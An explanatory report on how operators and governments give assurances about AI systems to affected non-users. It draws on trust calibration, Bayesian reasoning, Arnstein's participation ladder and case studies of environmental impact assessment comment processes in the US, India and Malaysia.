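# Giving assurances about AI systems to people who are affected by them but do not use them

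## Who the affected non-users are and what an assurance to them must do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems affect many people who do not use them. Welfare offices score applicants with software, taxi companies send driverless cars down streets full of pedestrians, and programmers let software agents write to strangers. An affected non-user is someone affected by an AI system who neither operates it nor chose to have it used. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the system or sends an agent to act. Operators, and the governments that license them, often tell non-users that a system is acceptably safe or fair. An assurance is such a claim backed by evidence and by someone who answers for it. Researchers studying trust in AI have mostly asked how a user's trust can come to match a system's reliability, and most of their answers depend on the user being able to try the system,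 watch what it does and stop using it.

In 2021 Robert Williams sued the Detroit police, who had falsely arrested him after using facial recognition software. With the support of the American Civil Liberties Union, he sought compensation and changes in how the city's police use the technology. He had not chosen the software and had no record of its earlier searches to judge it by. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, use his case to illustrate an oddity in American law, which let him demand a change only because the system had injured him personally. If such software was trained on racially biased photographs, everyone who resembles the people it misidentifies runs a higher risk of arrest, but the law gives them no way to challenge the training data itself.

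### Three positions

Williams was a decision subject, a non-user about whom a system makes or informs a decision. Applicants for jobs, loans and welfare are decision subjects too. They usually can't see the system at work. Metcalf and colleagues note that a candidate whom software has screened out of a job interview would not necessarily know that software made the choice. They cite German journalists who tested a hiring system that scored interview videos for traits such as conscientiousness and neuroticism. Adding a bookcase to the background or changing the tint of the video shifted the scores significantly, which no candidate could have learned from her own rejection.

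People whom an AI agent contacts or acts on are in a different position. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages or driving, with little step-by-step supervision. Someone who receives a message from an agent at least has the message and can answer it. But she may not know who sent the agent, whether that person is watching, or that she is dealing with software, even where the law requires the operator to tell her.

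Bystanders share a space with a system whose task does not concern them in particular. Unlike a job applicant assessed by a screening program, a pedestrian near a driverless taxi can see the system, but she cannot see how it would respond if she stumbled into the road. The boundaries between these positions are loose, since a pedestrian hit by the car is no longer just a bystander. The same person may occupy all of these positions in a week while being an ordinary user of some other system.

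The literature has focused less on these people than on users. Knowles, Richards and Kroeger (2022), in *The Many Facets of Trust in AI*, analysed texts on trust in AI compiled by a working group of academics and industry professionals, and found that users were the dominant kind of truster in them. The finding reflects what specialists thought relevant, since the collection was not a systematic sample. Knowles and colleagues call the people affected by a system "subjects" and observe that subjects cannot stop using a system because they do not use it. They also describe "controllers", the developers, purchasers and regulators who decide what counts as trustworthy, and warn that controllers' criteria may differ from those of subjects. For instance, lay notions of fairness do not always match the statistical definitions that engineers use. An assurance can therefore be true by the controllers'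 standard without telling subjects what they wanted to know.

### Calibrated trust, and why operators can reach it

The engineers Lee and See give the standard account of well-placed trust in machines in *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, where an agent may be a person or a machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can actually do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust falls short of the machine's capability, as when workers in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of using them.

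An assurance should not aim simply to increase trust, because distrust of an untrustworthy system is also warranted. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) stresses this point, and reports that Lee and See's definition of trust is still the one AI researchers use most often. In the paper's experiment, 1,485 participants watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the field's most common trust questionnaire. Their answers fitted a model with separate factors for trust and distrust better than a single scale. If trust and distrust are separate, an operator who shows that an announcement raised people's trust has not yet shown that it reduced their distrust.

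Lee and See's definition of trust does not fit a non-user well. A welfare office does not use a fraud score to help an applicant achieve her goals, and she is vulnerable to it whether or not she is willing to be. She can sensibly hope only that the system will not harm her or treat her unfairly. Her trust also guides different actions from an operator's. An applicant who trusts the system too much lets a wrong decision stand without appeal, while one who trusts it too little may never apply for a benefit she is entitled to.

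The larger difficulty is how she could get her trust right. Lee and See describe a loop in which operators rely on a machine, see how it performs, adjust their trust, and rely on it more or less the next time. Trust drops after a passing fault and then gradually recovers. In one study they review, a model of this gradual adjustment accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. But operators who distrust a machine leave it idle and learn nothing more about it. Lee and See conclude that in most cases people must rely on automation before their trust in it can grow.

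So an operator needs repeated use, feedback on each use and the freedom to stop. A decision subject may encounter the system only once, learns the result without learning whether it was correct, and cannot withdraw. She also cannot easily get the three kinds of information on which Lee and See base trust. Records of the system's performance are on the operator's computers, and the process by which it works may be a trade secret. She may know its purpose, but if that purpose is to catch fraud or reduce the number of applications, knowing it gives her little reassurance.

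Education does not close this gap either. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) treats calibration as a learning problem, to be solved by teaching people how machine learning works and where it fails. That helps someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot much more than it helps someone who does not know which system scored her, or even that one did.

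### What a few encounters can show

The disadvantage has a size. Suppose that a system fails in a fixed fraction p of encounters, independently each time. The chance of n encounters in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n clean encounters: any higher rate would have produced a run that clean less than one time in twenty. After 5 encounters the bound is about 45%. After 1,000 it is 0.3%. A fleet operator with a thousand uneventful trips has learned something useful. A pedestrian who has crossed safely in front of five driverless taxis cannot, on that evidence alone, rule out that they fail at two crossings in five. To bring the bound down to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 clean encounters, more than she will have in her life.

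Even this overstates what the non-user can learn, because the formula holds only if she would notice a failure. A pedestrian would notice a collision, though perhaps not a near miss. A rejected job applicant cannot tell a mistaken rejection from a sound one, so her n is effectively zero however many jobs she applies for.

Non-users together have thousands of encounters, and in principle their pooled experience could settle the matter. But the operator usually holds that information, so a non-user must rely on what others tell her. Metcalf and colleagues describe developers as having something close to a monopoly on information about how their systems work. They add that developers have a reason not to look too closely, since a company can be liable for failing to act on dangers it knew of.

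People do this constantly, and Lee and See explain how. They trust engineers they have never met because they know that training and regulation stand behind the role. They also trust by reputation and gossip, which can mislead. False alarms normally make people slower to respond to a warning system, but in one experiment that Lee and See cite, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect.

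### When an assurance is informative

An assurance is informative, and should change a listener's belief, if its author would have been less likely to give it had the system been unsafe or unfair. By Bayes' rule, the listener's odds that the system is safe after hearing the assurance equal their initial odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of hearing the assurance if the system is safe divided by the probability of hearing it if the system is unsafe.

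Suppose a resident thinks it 80% likely that a system is safe, which is odds of 4 to 1. The operator then states that safety is its highest priority. If operators of safe systems always say this and operators of unsafe ones say it 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Her odds rise to 4.44 to 1, and her confidence rises to about 82%. The statement gives her almost no evidence that the system is safe, even if it is sincere.

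Now suppose instead that the system has passed a check that 95% of safe systems and 20% of unsafe ones pass. The ratio is 4.75, the odds become 19 to 1, and her confidence rises to 95%. An assurance that can raise confidence this much must also be able to lower it. If the system fails the check, the ratio is 0.05/0.80, the odds fall to 1 to 4, and she should be only 20% confident that the system is safe.

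These figures are invented for illustration, and the resident would seldom know the real ones. But she can often find out whether something has raised the 20% chance that an unsafe system passes. If operators can take the check three times, with independent results, and publish only a pass, an unsafe system has a 49% chance of passing at least once, and a safe system is almost certain to. The same certificate then raises her confidence only to 89%. Such selective reporting is easy because, as Metcalf and colleagues point out, developers do most of the documenting and can choose which features and consequences to document.

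### Trustworthiness and power

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. She distinguishes trust, which people give or withhold, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution they are judging. Pollsters can easily measure trust, but trust is valuable to those who place it only if they place it well, and a poll showing that many people trust a bank is no evidence that the bank deserves it. Trustworthiness is hard to observe, O'Neill says, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are, or nobody would deal with them. In terms of Bayes' rule, they will copy any reassuring statement that is easy to copy, which pushes its likelihood ratio towards 1.

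In daily life people overcome this by dealing with each other repeatedly. They cannot do so with distant institutions or expertise they don't understand, and O'Neill concludes that they need indirect evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Audits and other systems of accountability can supply it. These systems are meant both to give institutions a reason to behave well and to give outsiders a basis for judging them, but a system may do the first and fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which protects the hospital from liability but which the patient often cannot understand. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) applies the point to disclosure in general. Transparency puts content in the public domain, but people short of time or knowledge may be unable to find, follow or assess it.

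O'Neill's account of how public trust has changed is less secure than her distinction. In 2009 she said that trust had fallen during the decades when accountability grew stricter, but by 2017 she held that the polls showed little change. Her argument about what trust is for does not depend on whether trust fell.

People may have good evidence and still have no say. The usual starting point on this problem is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969). Sherry Arnstein had advised the US government on citizen participation in Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. She ranked what she had seen there and elsewhere on eight rungs, by how much power residents had over the result. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials set out to "educate" or "cure" the participants. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, which she calls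 tokenism because people may hear, be heard and even advise, while officials keep the right to decide. Only the top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, give residents real bargaining power or a majority of the votes.

Arnstein's cases show tokenistic consultation, in which officials inform people or hear them but give them no power over the outcome. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, black representatives objected that a plan put four playgrounds in the white half of a neighbourhood and two in the black half. An official replied with a long technical explanation of costs per square foot, which most residents did not understand, and the residents endorsed the plan. Federal observers knew that the budget allowed fairer options. In New Haven, Connecticut, officials brought a finished proposal to a large, mostly hostile crowd and asked for a show of hands on whether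 anyone favoured a health clinic. Arnstein adds that people who are informed late in the planning have little opportunity to influence it.

The ladder is a simplification, as she acknowledged, because the real world might need 150 rungs and neither officials nor residents are a single bloc. One of her own examples also shows that consultation can change a programme. Planners in Denver had assumed that poor residents needed consumer education because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the same shopkeepers gave them credit and cashed their cheques, and the programme replaced the lessons with new credit institutions. The residents had this effect without being given control, so it is better to look for what changed than to rely on a procedure's rung. The ladder also does not measure the quality of safety evidence, which can be worthless even when residents hold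 a majority on a board and excellent even when they have no vote.

### From environmental to algorithmic impact assessment

Environmental law had meanwhile tried to give affected people both evidence and a say. An environmental impact assessment is a study of a project's likely effects, made before approval and usually opened to public comment. People who wanted governments to be accountable for their software used it as a model. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a sequence for public agencies: a review before the agency acquires a system, disclosure, a comment period, a further period in which people can challenge the process, and regular renewal. They compared the framework to an environmental impact assessment and meant it to help communities judge where, if anywhere, automated systems are acceptable.

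What such a document can achieve depends on who has the power to act on it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. For AI, the actor is a developer or operator and the forum is a regulator. Metcalf and colleagues start from this definition but argue that a third party is needed, a public that can hold the regulator to account. They argue that when companies carry out the oversight a regulator demands of them, the regulator's idea of compliance drifts towards the companies' own, and that only such a public will correct this.

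Environmental law gives the public some means to do this. Opponents of a project can argue in court that an assessment left out effects that matter to them, that it measured those effects badly, or that the agency should have recommended a less harmful design. Courts often decide such cases on whether the agency followed proper procedure, without ruling on who was right about the damage. Even this limited review is hard to get for an algorithm, because US federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and fear of harm is not enough. Plaintiffs have done better in Europe at least once, when ride-hailing drivers sued Uber and its competitor Ola and won disclosure of data about their earnings, work assignments and suspensions.

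The case for a third party rests on an analogy with environmental assessment, which has its own failures, but practitioners do report the weakness that the analogy predicts. *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (Rakova and Dobbe, 2023) cites a survey of 189 people working on or around algorithmic audits. They said their biggest challenges were a lack of willingness to commission audits and a lack of power to enforce them. The paper draws on the history of environmental justice campaigns to recommend, among other things, that people have meaningful access to redress.

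### Five questions

Together, these arguments lead to five questions to ask of any assurance to non-users. These questions are not an established standard, and others might divide the issues differently.

1. Reach: did the assurance reach the people whom the system affects?
2. Timing: did it come before the decision?
3. Checkability: could someone independent check it?
4. Influence: could their response change the outcome?
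5. Remedy: what follows if it proves false?

Publishing an assurance does not ensure that it reaches the people affected. A police force may post its software's accuracy figures on a website that nobody like Williams will ever open, or in a form that only a statistician can read. Timing matters too, as Arnstein's point about late information shows, and the assurance should come before the decision that affects the non-user. For a bystander, that is the permit that lets the cars onto the street, and for a job applicant it is the moment when a score starts to count. Outsiders must also be able to check the claim, because otherwise a false claim is as easy to make as a true one. The checker need not be the non-user, who rarely has the time or the expertise, but must be someone whom the operator cannot choose, pay off or keep from the data. Influence is better judged by the Denver example than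 by the number of meetings held. Something in the plan should have changed, or at least been open to change, because of what people said.

Remedy compensates people after harm is done, but it also affects how much an assurance is worth when it is given. In the earlier example of the resident, owners of unsafe systems made the operator's empty statement 90% of the time because they risked nothing by making it. If a false statement brought a heavy penalty and only 20% of them still made it, her confidence on hearing it should rise from 80% to about 95%, even though the words are the same and no one has run a test.

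## Public comment on US environmental impact statements

Reisman and colleagues modelled their proposal for algorithms on environmental impact assessment, which began with the US National Environmental Policy Act. The Act became law in 1970 and covers projects that a federal agency builds, funds or licenses. If a project is likely to have significant effects, the agency must study them first and publish the result as an environmental impact statement. People who live near a planned dam or mine usually did not ask for it and will not run it, much like people affected by an AI system they do not use. The statement is the agency's assurance to these residents. From 1978 until 2025, government-wide regulations entitled them to read a draft and object to it before the agency decided.

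### From notice to decision

An agency usually starts with a short environmental assessment to see whether a project's effects would be significant. If they would be, it goes on to a full statement, for which the House Natural Resources Committee (2025) gives these usual steps:

1. Notice of intent: the agency announces in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, that it will prepare a statement.
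2. Scoping: other agencies, tribes and the public suggest which effects and alternatives it should study.
3. Draft statement: the agency describes the project and several alternatives to it, estimates the effects of each, and says which one it prefers.
4. Comment period: anyone may respond to the draft, for at least 45 days.
5. Final statement: the agency revises the draft and responds to substantive comments.
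6. Record of decision: after a further 30 days, the agency publishes its choice, its reasons and any mitigation, meaning the measures it will take to reduce the harm.

The Bureau of Land Management (2024), which manages federal land, followed this process for Rhyolite Ridge, a lithium mine planned in Nevada. It took comments on the draft statement from April 19 to June 3, 2024, held meetings in a community centre, in a town hall and online, and received 15,622 comment letters.

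None of these steps obliges an agency to choose the least harmful alternative, or the one that most commenters want. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that advises on the Act, states in its rule *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that the Act does not mandate "particular results or substantive outcomes". The Act does not stop an agency from building a road that will destroy a wetland, provided the agency has disclosed the damage and replied to the people who objected. In California v. Block, a 1982 case cited by the environmental law firm Earthjustice (2025), an appeals court required "good faith, reasoned analysis" in response to comments, but an agency can still reject an objection after analysing it.

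On Arnstein's ladder, this procedure would count as consultation. Her Denver example showed that consultation can change a plan, so the useful question is how often it does.

### How often comments change a project

In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) examined 108 environmental impact statements from a 22-year period. They recorded what agencies changed and whether the agencies cited public comments as the reason. They conclude that comments substantively altered the decision in 62% of cases.

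| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Of these, agency credited comments |
|---|---|---|
| Project alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 |
| Mitigation plan | 45 of 108 | 45 |
| Choice of preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 |

Two of the paper's headline figures do not match these counts. Comments changed the alternatives in 69 statements, which is already 64% of the total, so the 62% cannot be the share with at least one change of any kind. It must be based on a narrower definition or a different set of cases. The paper also says that comments led to an entirely new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but 21 of 104 is 20%. Perhaps the 11% covers only alternatives that were missing from the draft, and the other cases were switches between alternatives already in it. The first discrepancy hardly matters, and in an article for the *Arizona Daily Star* Stava, Emerson and colleagues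 say that the public changed nearly two-thirds of projects. The second matters more because a new preferred alternative is the largest of these changes, and it is unclear whether comments produce one in a tenth of cases or a fifth.

A larger doubt is whether agencies credit comments accurately. An agency may have to show a court that it considered the comments, so it has a reason to credit them with any change it makes. Agencies credited comments for every change to mitigation plans and preferred alternatives, and it would be surprising if a budget cut or an engineer's second thoughts had caused none of them. If an agency would credit comments whatever the cause, its credit is no evidence that they caused the change. Still, agencies do not credit comments automatically, since they did not do so in 9 of the 78 statements with changed alternatives. The changes themselves are also documented,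 whatever caused them.

Ulibarri, Scott and Pérez Figueroa (2019), in *How does stakeholder involvement affect environmental impact assessment?*, compared the documents themselves rather than relying on the agencies' explanations. They found 47 water and energy projects in California with final statements from 2012 to 2017, and could obtain the draft, the comments and the final version for 27 of them. They trained a neural network to label each sentence by topic, using seven categories: water, air, biodiversity, habitat, aesthetics, socio-cultural resources and climate change. They calculated each topic's share of the labelled sentences in the draft, the comments and the final statement. They reasoned that if the agencies had absorbed the comments, the topics the public cared about should take up more of the final text.

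They found no such shift. The comments on a project often had a very different emphasis from the draft statement, but the final statement closely matched the draft, and no topic's average share changed by an amount distinguishable from zero. California was a favourable place to look for an effect because its own assessment law has fairly strong rules on participation.

Ulibarri and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of the public's influence. An agency could reverse its conclusion about an endangered species in the same number of words, and the shares would stay the same, although the researchers saw no substantial reversals in the cases they read by hand. Comments may also have had their effect earlier, during scoping, or officials with decades of practice may have anticipated the objections when they wrote the draft.

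A rough calculation shows how both studies can be right. The median statement in the Californian sample had 5,447 sentences, and about 36% of sentences dealt with one of the seven topics, so a typical statement would have roughly 1,960 such sentences. Suppose residents persuade an agency to move a power line away from a nesting site, and the agency adds twenty sentences about habitat to explain the move. If 15% of the 1,960 sentences were about habitat before, the share would rise to 15.9%. Stava and colleagues would count this as a changed project, but Ulibarri and colleagues would have great difficulty detecting it. Adding a new alternative might not alter the shares at all, because the agency would have to describe its effects on water, air and all the other topics.

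Together, the two results suggest that comments often lead agencies to adjust a project but seldom change their view of which effects deserve attention. Neither study compared projects that had a comment period with similar ones that had none, so it is unknown how much the agencies would have changed anyway.

### Whose comments get an answer

The 62% is a share of environmental impact statements, so it doesn't measure how many commenters got what they asked for. Federal agencies invite comments from state agencies, tribes, companies and residents. If an agency adopts one suggestion from a state wildlife department and rejects those of five hundred neighbours, comments have still changed the decision.

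Individual residents seem to do badly when they comment. Eckerd's *Citizen Language and Administrative Response* (2014) found that residents wrote in everyday language about harm to particular people, while officials replied in technical language about total effects and mostly defended what they had already decided. Arnstein described residents of Providence having the same experience. Ulibarri and colleagues report that Eckerd found more than half of all comments received only minimal acknowledgement in the final statement, and up to 80% at some agencies. Organised interest groups were more likely than individual residents to get a substantive reply.

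Some of this inequality is defensible. When the Council on Environmental Quality asked for comments on withdrawing its regulations, about 90,000 of the 108,385 submissions were form letters from organised campaigns, and only about 457 were unique. No agency could usefully answer each copy of a form letter, and officials can do more with a survey of local wells than with a general fear of pollution. But producing a useful comment takes time and training. The median draft in the Californian sample was 475 pages long, excluding appendices, so a resident with 45 days would have to read more than ten pages a day before writing anything.

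Federal agencies also invite comments on new regulations, and evidence from that process suggests that who makes an argument matters too. *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* examines a random sample of 182 such cases. Community groups from the places most exposed to pollution, and tribal governments, were among the least likely to have their demands met. Policy was more likely to change when public interest law organisations raised concerns about environmental justice. These organisations may choose cases that they expect to win, so the comparison does not prove that their involvement caused the changes, but it is consistent with the advantage that Eckerd found for organised groups.

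### Comment rights since 2025

The Council on Environmental Quality created the right to comment on a draft in its 1978 regulations, under an order by President Carter, and the right was never in the Act. Congress first added public comment to the Act in 2023, and required it only at the notice of intent. The same amendments gave agencies two years to complete a statement. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Carter's order. A month later the Council issued a rule removing all its regulations under the Act, and it made the rule final without changes in January 2026.

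Each agency now sets its own procedure. The Department of the Interior, which includes the Bureau of Land Management, has made draft statements optional. Its bureaus do not have to request comments after the notice of intent, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Department of the Interior Finalizes NEPA Procedures* (2026). Earthjustice notes that the Department of Agriculture has also made drafts optional, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission still requires them.

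In its final rule, the Department of the Interior (2026) defends the change by arguing that Congress chose to require comment at only one stage, and that compulsory comment periods could make the new deadlines harder to meet. It adds that its bureaus have regularly invited comments on drafts anyway, for instance on a timber project in Oregon and a road in Yellowstone. Other agencies have done so too. The U.S. Navy, for example, gave the public 60 days to respond to a draft in spring 2026 (*Public Comments*, 2026).

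The department received about 6,601 submissions on this rule, and none changed its view that it should cut back the regulations. It restored binding rules on how other governments can take part as cooperating agencies, which many commenters had requested, but declined to restore the public's right to comment on drafts.

Public comment has almost disappeared for some projects. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *NEPA — Department of the Interior* describes emergency arrangements of April 2025 for fossil fuels, uranium and critical minerals. Bureaus complete an environmental assessment in 14 days without seeking comment, or a full impact statement in 28 days, for which they can choose whether to seek comment. The department announced that it would take 14 days to assess the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, an assessment that would typically have taken a year. Two environmental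 organisations are challenging the department's new procedures in court, partly over the loss of public participation.

The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, which concerned a railway in Utah, made it harder for commenters to challenge agencies in court, though it did not abolish any right to comment. The Court told judges to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions, so a resident who thinks an agency brushed aside her objection has less chance of persuading a judge. It also held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place. The impact statement for a new railway may therefore leave out the effects on people who live beside a refinery that the railway would supply.

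Courts had sometimes protected the comment period. Earthjustice cites Montana Wildlife Federation v. Haaland, an appeals court ruling from earlier in 2025, which found that the Bureau of Land Management acted unlawfully when it cut the time for comment on oil and gas lease sales from 30 days to ten just to speed up the sales. Earthjustice argues that Seven County does not allow agencies to weaken their procedures. Xuereb (2026) argues in *The Price of Speed* that the decision speeds up the wider retreat from environmental review and redistributes risk.

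### The five questions

Comment periods reach organised groups more reliably than people who live near a project. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* describes the review of the Black Mesa coal mine, on and near Navajo and Hopi land. The agency wrote to eleven government and tribal bodies and advertised in English in newspapers and on the radio. Commenters complained that many local Navajo people had received no notice and that translations into indigenous languages were inaccurate and incomplete. The agency held twelve hearings, but people objected that these fell during the Hopi winter ceremonial season, when some reservation roads were impassable. Most federal projects never get a full environmental impact statement. Agencies completed 621 from 2013 to 2016 and 232 from 2021 to 2024.

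The traditional procedure does well on timing because the public sees the draft before the agency commits itself, though the choice may already have narrowed by then. Ulibarri and colleagues note that agencies often considered ten or more alternatives during scoping, but only one or two were under serious consideration in the draft. This supports the newer rule, which guarantees comment at the very start, when the agency issues its notice of intent. Residents can then tell the agency what they know about their land, but they have no assurance to dispute because the agency has not yet made any claim about the project's effects.

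If publishing a draft is optional, the main risk is that outsiders lose the chance to check the agency's work. A published draft lets a hydrologist at a university, or one hired by opponents, test the agency's figures while the agency can still change them. This is especially important because the company seeking the permit may write the assessment itself. When AquaBounty sought approval for its genetically modified salmon, the Food and Drug Administration relied on the company's own assessment, which found few risks. The agency decided that no full statement was necessary, so there was no draft statement for the public to comment on. The Department of the Interior's procedures require its bureaus to verify an applicant's analysis independently, but this is a weaker safeguard if critics cannot check the analysis too.

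The public mostly influences how a project goes ahead. Critics cited in *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements* object that people can comment on how to regulate an activity but cannot prevent it. The high rate of change that Stava and colleagues found may no longer be a good guide, because many comment periods are now voluntary and agencies can skip them for the projects on which they expect the most damaging objections.

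The remedy for a bad statement is a lawsuit, and opponents file about 100 to 150 a year under the Act, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. A judge can order the agency to do more analysis, which may delay a project for a long time and gives agencies a reason to be thorough. The agency may still make the same choice afterward. If the agency followed the procedure but wells near a mine run dry when the statement said they would not, the Act gives their owners no compensation.

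## Public hearings in India, written comments in Malaysia, secret talks in Louisiana

Many countries besides the United States require environmental impact assessments, and in several of them critics call public participation tokenistic. They may mean that officials ask for opinions after committing to a project, that officials consider only comments a lay person could not write, or that officials hide the facts people need in order to comment at all. These failures often occur together, but fixing one may not fix the others.

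### Where the hearing falls in India

India made environmental impact assessments compulsory in 1994 and added public hearings in 1997. As *Meta-analysis of EIA public hearings in the state of Gujarat, India* (2014) explains, a project goes through up to four stages under rules revised in 2006. Officials decide whether it needs a full assessment (screening) and what the assessment must cover (scoping). The company's consultants then write a draft, which goes to public consultation. Anyone present at a hearing at or near the site may question the company, and other people with a stake in the environmental effects are invited to comment in writing. The company revises the assessment to address their points. In the last stage, appraisal, the government reviews the final version and decides whether to grant clearance.

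This timing is good in principle, because residents can examine a definite claim about the project's effects before the government clears the project. But in *Locating the Public in Indian Environmental Decision-making* (2023), Kapoor and Dinesh conclude that hearings rarely affect a project's fate and have become perfunctory. They object that people are heard only once, without adequate follow-up by the company or the authorities. The government can also easily change the rules on hearings without the usual public notice. Between 2006 and 2020 it made 35 of its 50 amendments to the assessment rules this way, on the ground that skipping the notice was in the public interest.

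### What people raised in Gujarat

The Gujarat analysis used the official minutes of 100 hearings held from 2007 to 2012, and sorted the issues local people raised into six categories. The hearings were about factories making drugs and their ingredients, cement works, highways, oil and gas exploration, and thermal power stations.

| Category | Share of issues raised |
|---|---|
| Environment and pollution | 33% |
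| Jobs, land acquisition and compensation | 21% |
| General, such as the project's location | 19% |
| Infrastructure, such as roads and drinking water | 13% |
| The company's track record | 12% |
| The hearing itself, such as its language | 2% |

People raised jobs more often than any other single issue. Jobs came up 135 times, or 10.2% of the total, so the minutes must contain about 1,320 issues. That is about 13 per hearing, of which only about four concerned the environment. The environmental share ranged from 23.5% to 39.1% depending on the sector.

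The researchers conclude that the hearings are not serving their environmental purpose, and they suspect a bias towards economic development even at the environment's expense. Their figure of 33% is, if anything, too high for Gujarat's hearings as a whole, because they excluded records in which nobody had raised an environmental concern. But someone who asks for a job at a cement works has not agreed to breathe its dust. She may think that the plant will be built whatever she says, and that a job is the most she can hope to get from the hearing. A farmer who asks what the company will pay for his land is also asking about a harm the project will do to him, though the researchers did not count his question as environmental.

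Some of what people said was better than the conclusion suggests. Residents near clusters of power stations, cement works and drug factories objected that companies assessed each plant separately, although the plants would all pollute the same air and water. The researchers agree that the Indian format cannot handle such cumulative effects. When a company wanted to expand an existing plant, people asked about its past compliance and any closure orders against it, and they did not oppose some expansions by companies they thought had behaved well. This is close to calibrated trust, because people who had lived beside a plant for years judged the company's new promises by their repeated experience of it, which most affected non-users lack.

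The researchers counted what people raised at the hearings, not what companies changed in response, so their analysis of the minutes can't show whether the hearings were tokenistic. They noticed that companies offered few alternatives and often did not share them with the public. They also suggest that companies may use jobs and other benefits to draw attention away from environmental harm.

### The hearing at Chhabra

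At Chhabra, in the northern state of Rajasthan, a state-owned power company wants to expand a coal-fired plant that it first proposed in 2005. The state pollution control board held a public hearing on the expansion on February 7, 2025. Simran Grover and Anushree Agrawal describe the hearing in the online magazine IDR. They work for an Indian organisation that campaigns for a fairer energy system, and one of them attended with a colleague and submitted a written response, so their account is not neutral.

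The company's own monthly reports showed sulphur oxides and dust above the legal limits. A farmer said that the ash pond overflowed into streams and irrigation channels during the monsoon, and another said that ash had ruined his crop of opium poppies. In 2005 the company had assured people that the plant would bring better roads, schools, hospitals and steady jobs. It did provide land for a school, but a parent complained that the children of plant workers had filled the few places. Land had also been allotted for a dispensary, but it still had no doctors.

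They had much less information about the expansion. The board had to publish a summary of the assessment on its website at least 30 days before the hearing, and IDR reports that it did not. Key documents were either unavailable in Hindi, the local language, or not widely shared. A local leader had formally requested the assessment under India's freedom of information law and was still waiting for an answer. Grover and Agrawal did not establish whether the board had advertised the hearing properly.

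Most of the speakers were men with ties to the plant or political groups, and officials had given contractors and local politicians special seats near the podium. One worker said privately that others wanted to speak but feared reprisals from the contractors and managers in the room. The only woman who spoke said the plant had dismissed her unfairly, and officials asked her to calm down and sit.

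When people complained about pollution, the company replied that it would not happen in future. Officials ended the hearing after two hours because it had gone on too long, and told anyone with further concerns to submit them in writing within 24 hours. Two people who did so, a plant worker and a local resident, had received no reply by July. Grover and Agrawal report no change to the expansion. The people who attended had no sign that the hearing had any effect, though it might have had one later, since the appraisal committee still had to consider the objections before the government could clear the project.

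The charge of tokenism is therefore stronger at Chhabra than in the Gujarat figures. The hearing came at the right stage, but officials withheld the documents people needed, and the company answered evidence of past pollution with a promise it could have made even with no plan to stop polluting.

### Four thousand comments on Lynas

Malaysians can usually read a project's environmental impact assessment. *How Public Input Affects EIA Reports*, from the Malaysian environmental news site Macaranga, describes two chances for the public to take part when a project is likely to have larger effects. The developer's consultants must talk to local communities and designated environmental groups while they write the assessment. The Department of Environment then displays the finished assessment, typically for 30 days, and gives the public another 15 days to comment.

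In 2021 the rare earths company Lynas sought approval for a facility to dispose of radioactive waste from its refinery in the state of Pahang. The assessment drew about 4,000 comments, which was a record and 40 times the average. Most opposed the facility, but the department approved the assessment.

Officials and consultants reply that public opposition alone does not decide a review. G. Balamurugan, a consultant for more than 30 years, says that people along every urban railway he has worked on liked the project but wanted it somewhere else, and that nothing would get built if opposition were enough to stop a project. A committee reviews the assessment on technical grounds, and a comment can affect the review if it points out a gap or an error. The consultants respond with "taken note" to a comment that says only "I do not support this project".

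They have a good argument. The department says that almost all comments on most assessments are protests. If people protest against safe and unsafe projects alike, a protest is weak evidence that a particular project is unsafe. Four thousand people who dislike radioactive waste have not shown that the facility will leak, but one hydrologist who finds a mistake in the groundwater model might.

But this standard excludes most people who live near a project. In 2023 the department displayed an assessment of more than 1,000 pages for a new airport on Tioman Island. To finish it in 30 days, a person had to read at least 33 pages a day. Alvin Chelliah, who worked on the island for the conservation group Reef Check Malaysia, asked his staff to postpone their leave, and within weeks they had visited seven villages to explain the plan. The assessment predicted noise above acceptable levels, so he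 suggested that villagers who opposed the airport give noise as their reason. He did not know that the department could not use such a comment. The assessment already proposed measures against noise, so a useful comment had to show why those measures would not work.

The department asks a villager only whether a proposed measure will reduce the noise enough. She is a poor judge of that, though a good judge of whether she could live with the noise. Chelliah rang professionals on the mainland who could assess such measures, but few villages have a conservation group with those contacts, or money to hire experts. Another group, KUASA, has held mock sessions to prepare the Orang Asli, the indigenous people of the peninsula, for meetings with developers. This training helps people to take part, but it does not give them an engineer's knowledge of noise or radioactive waste.

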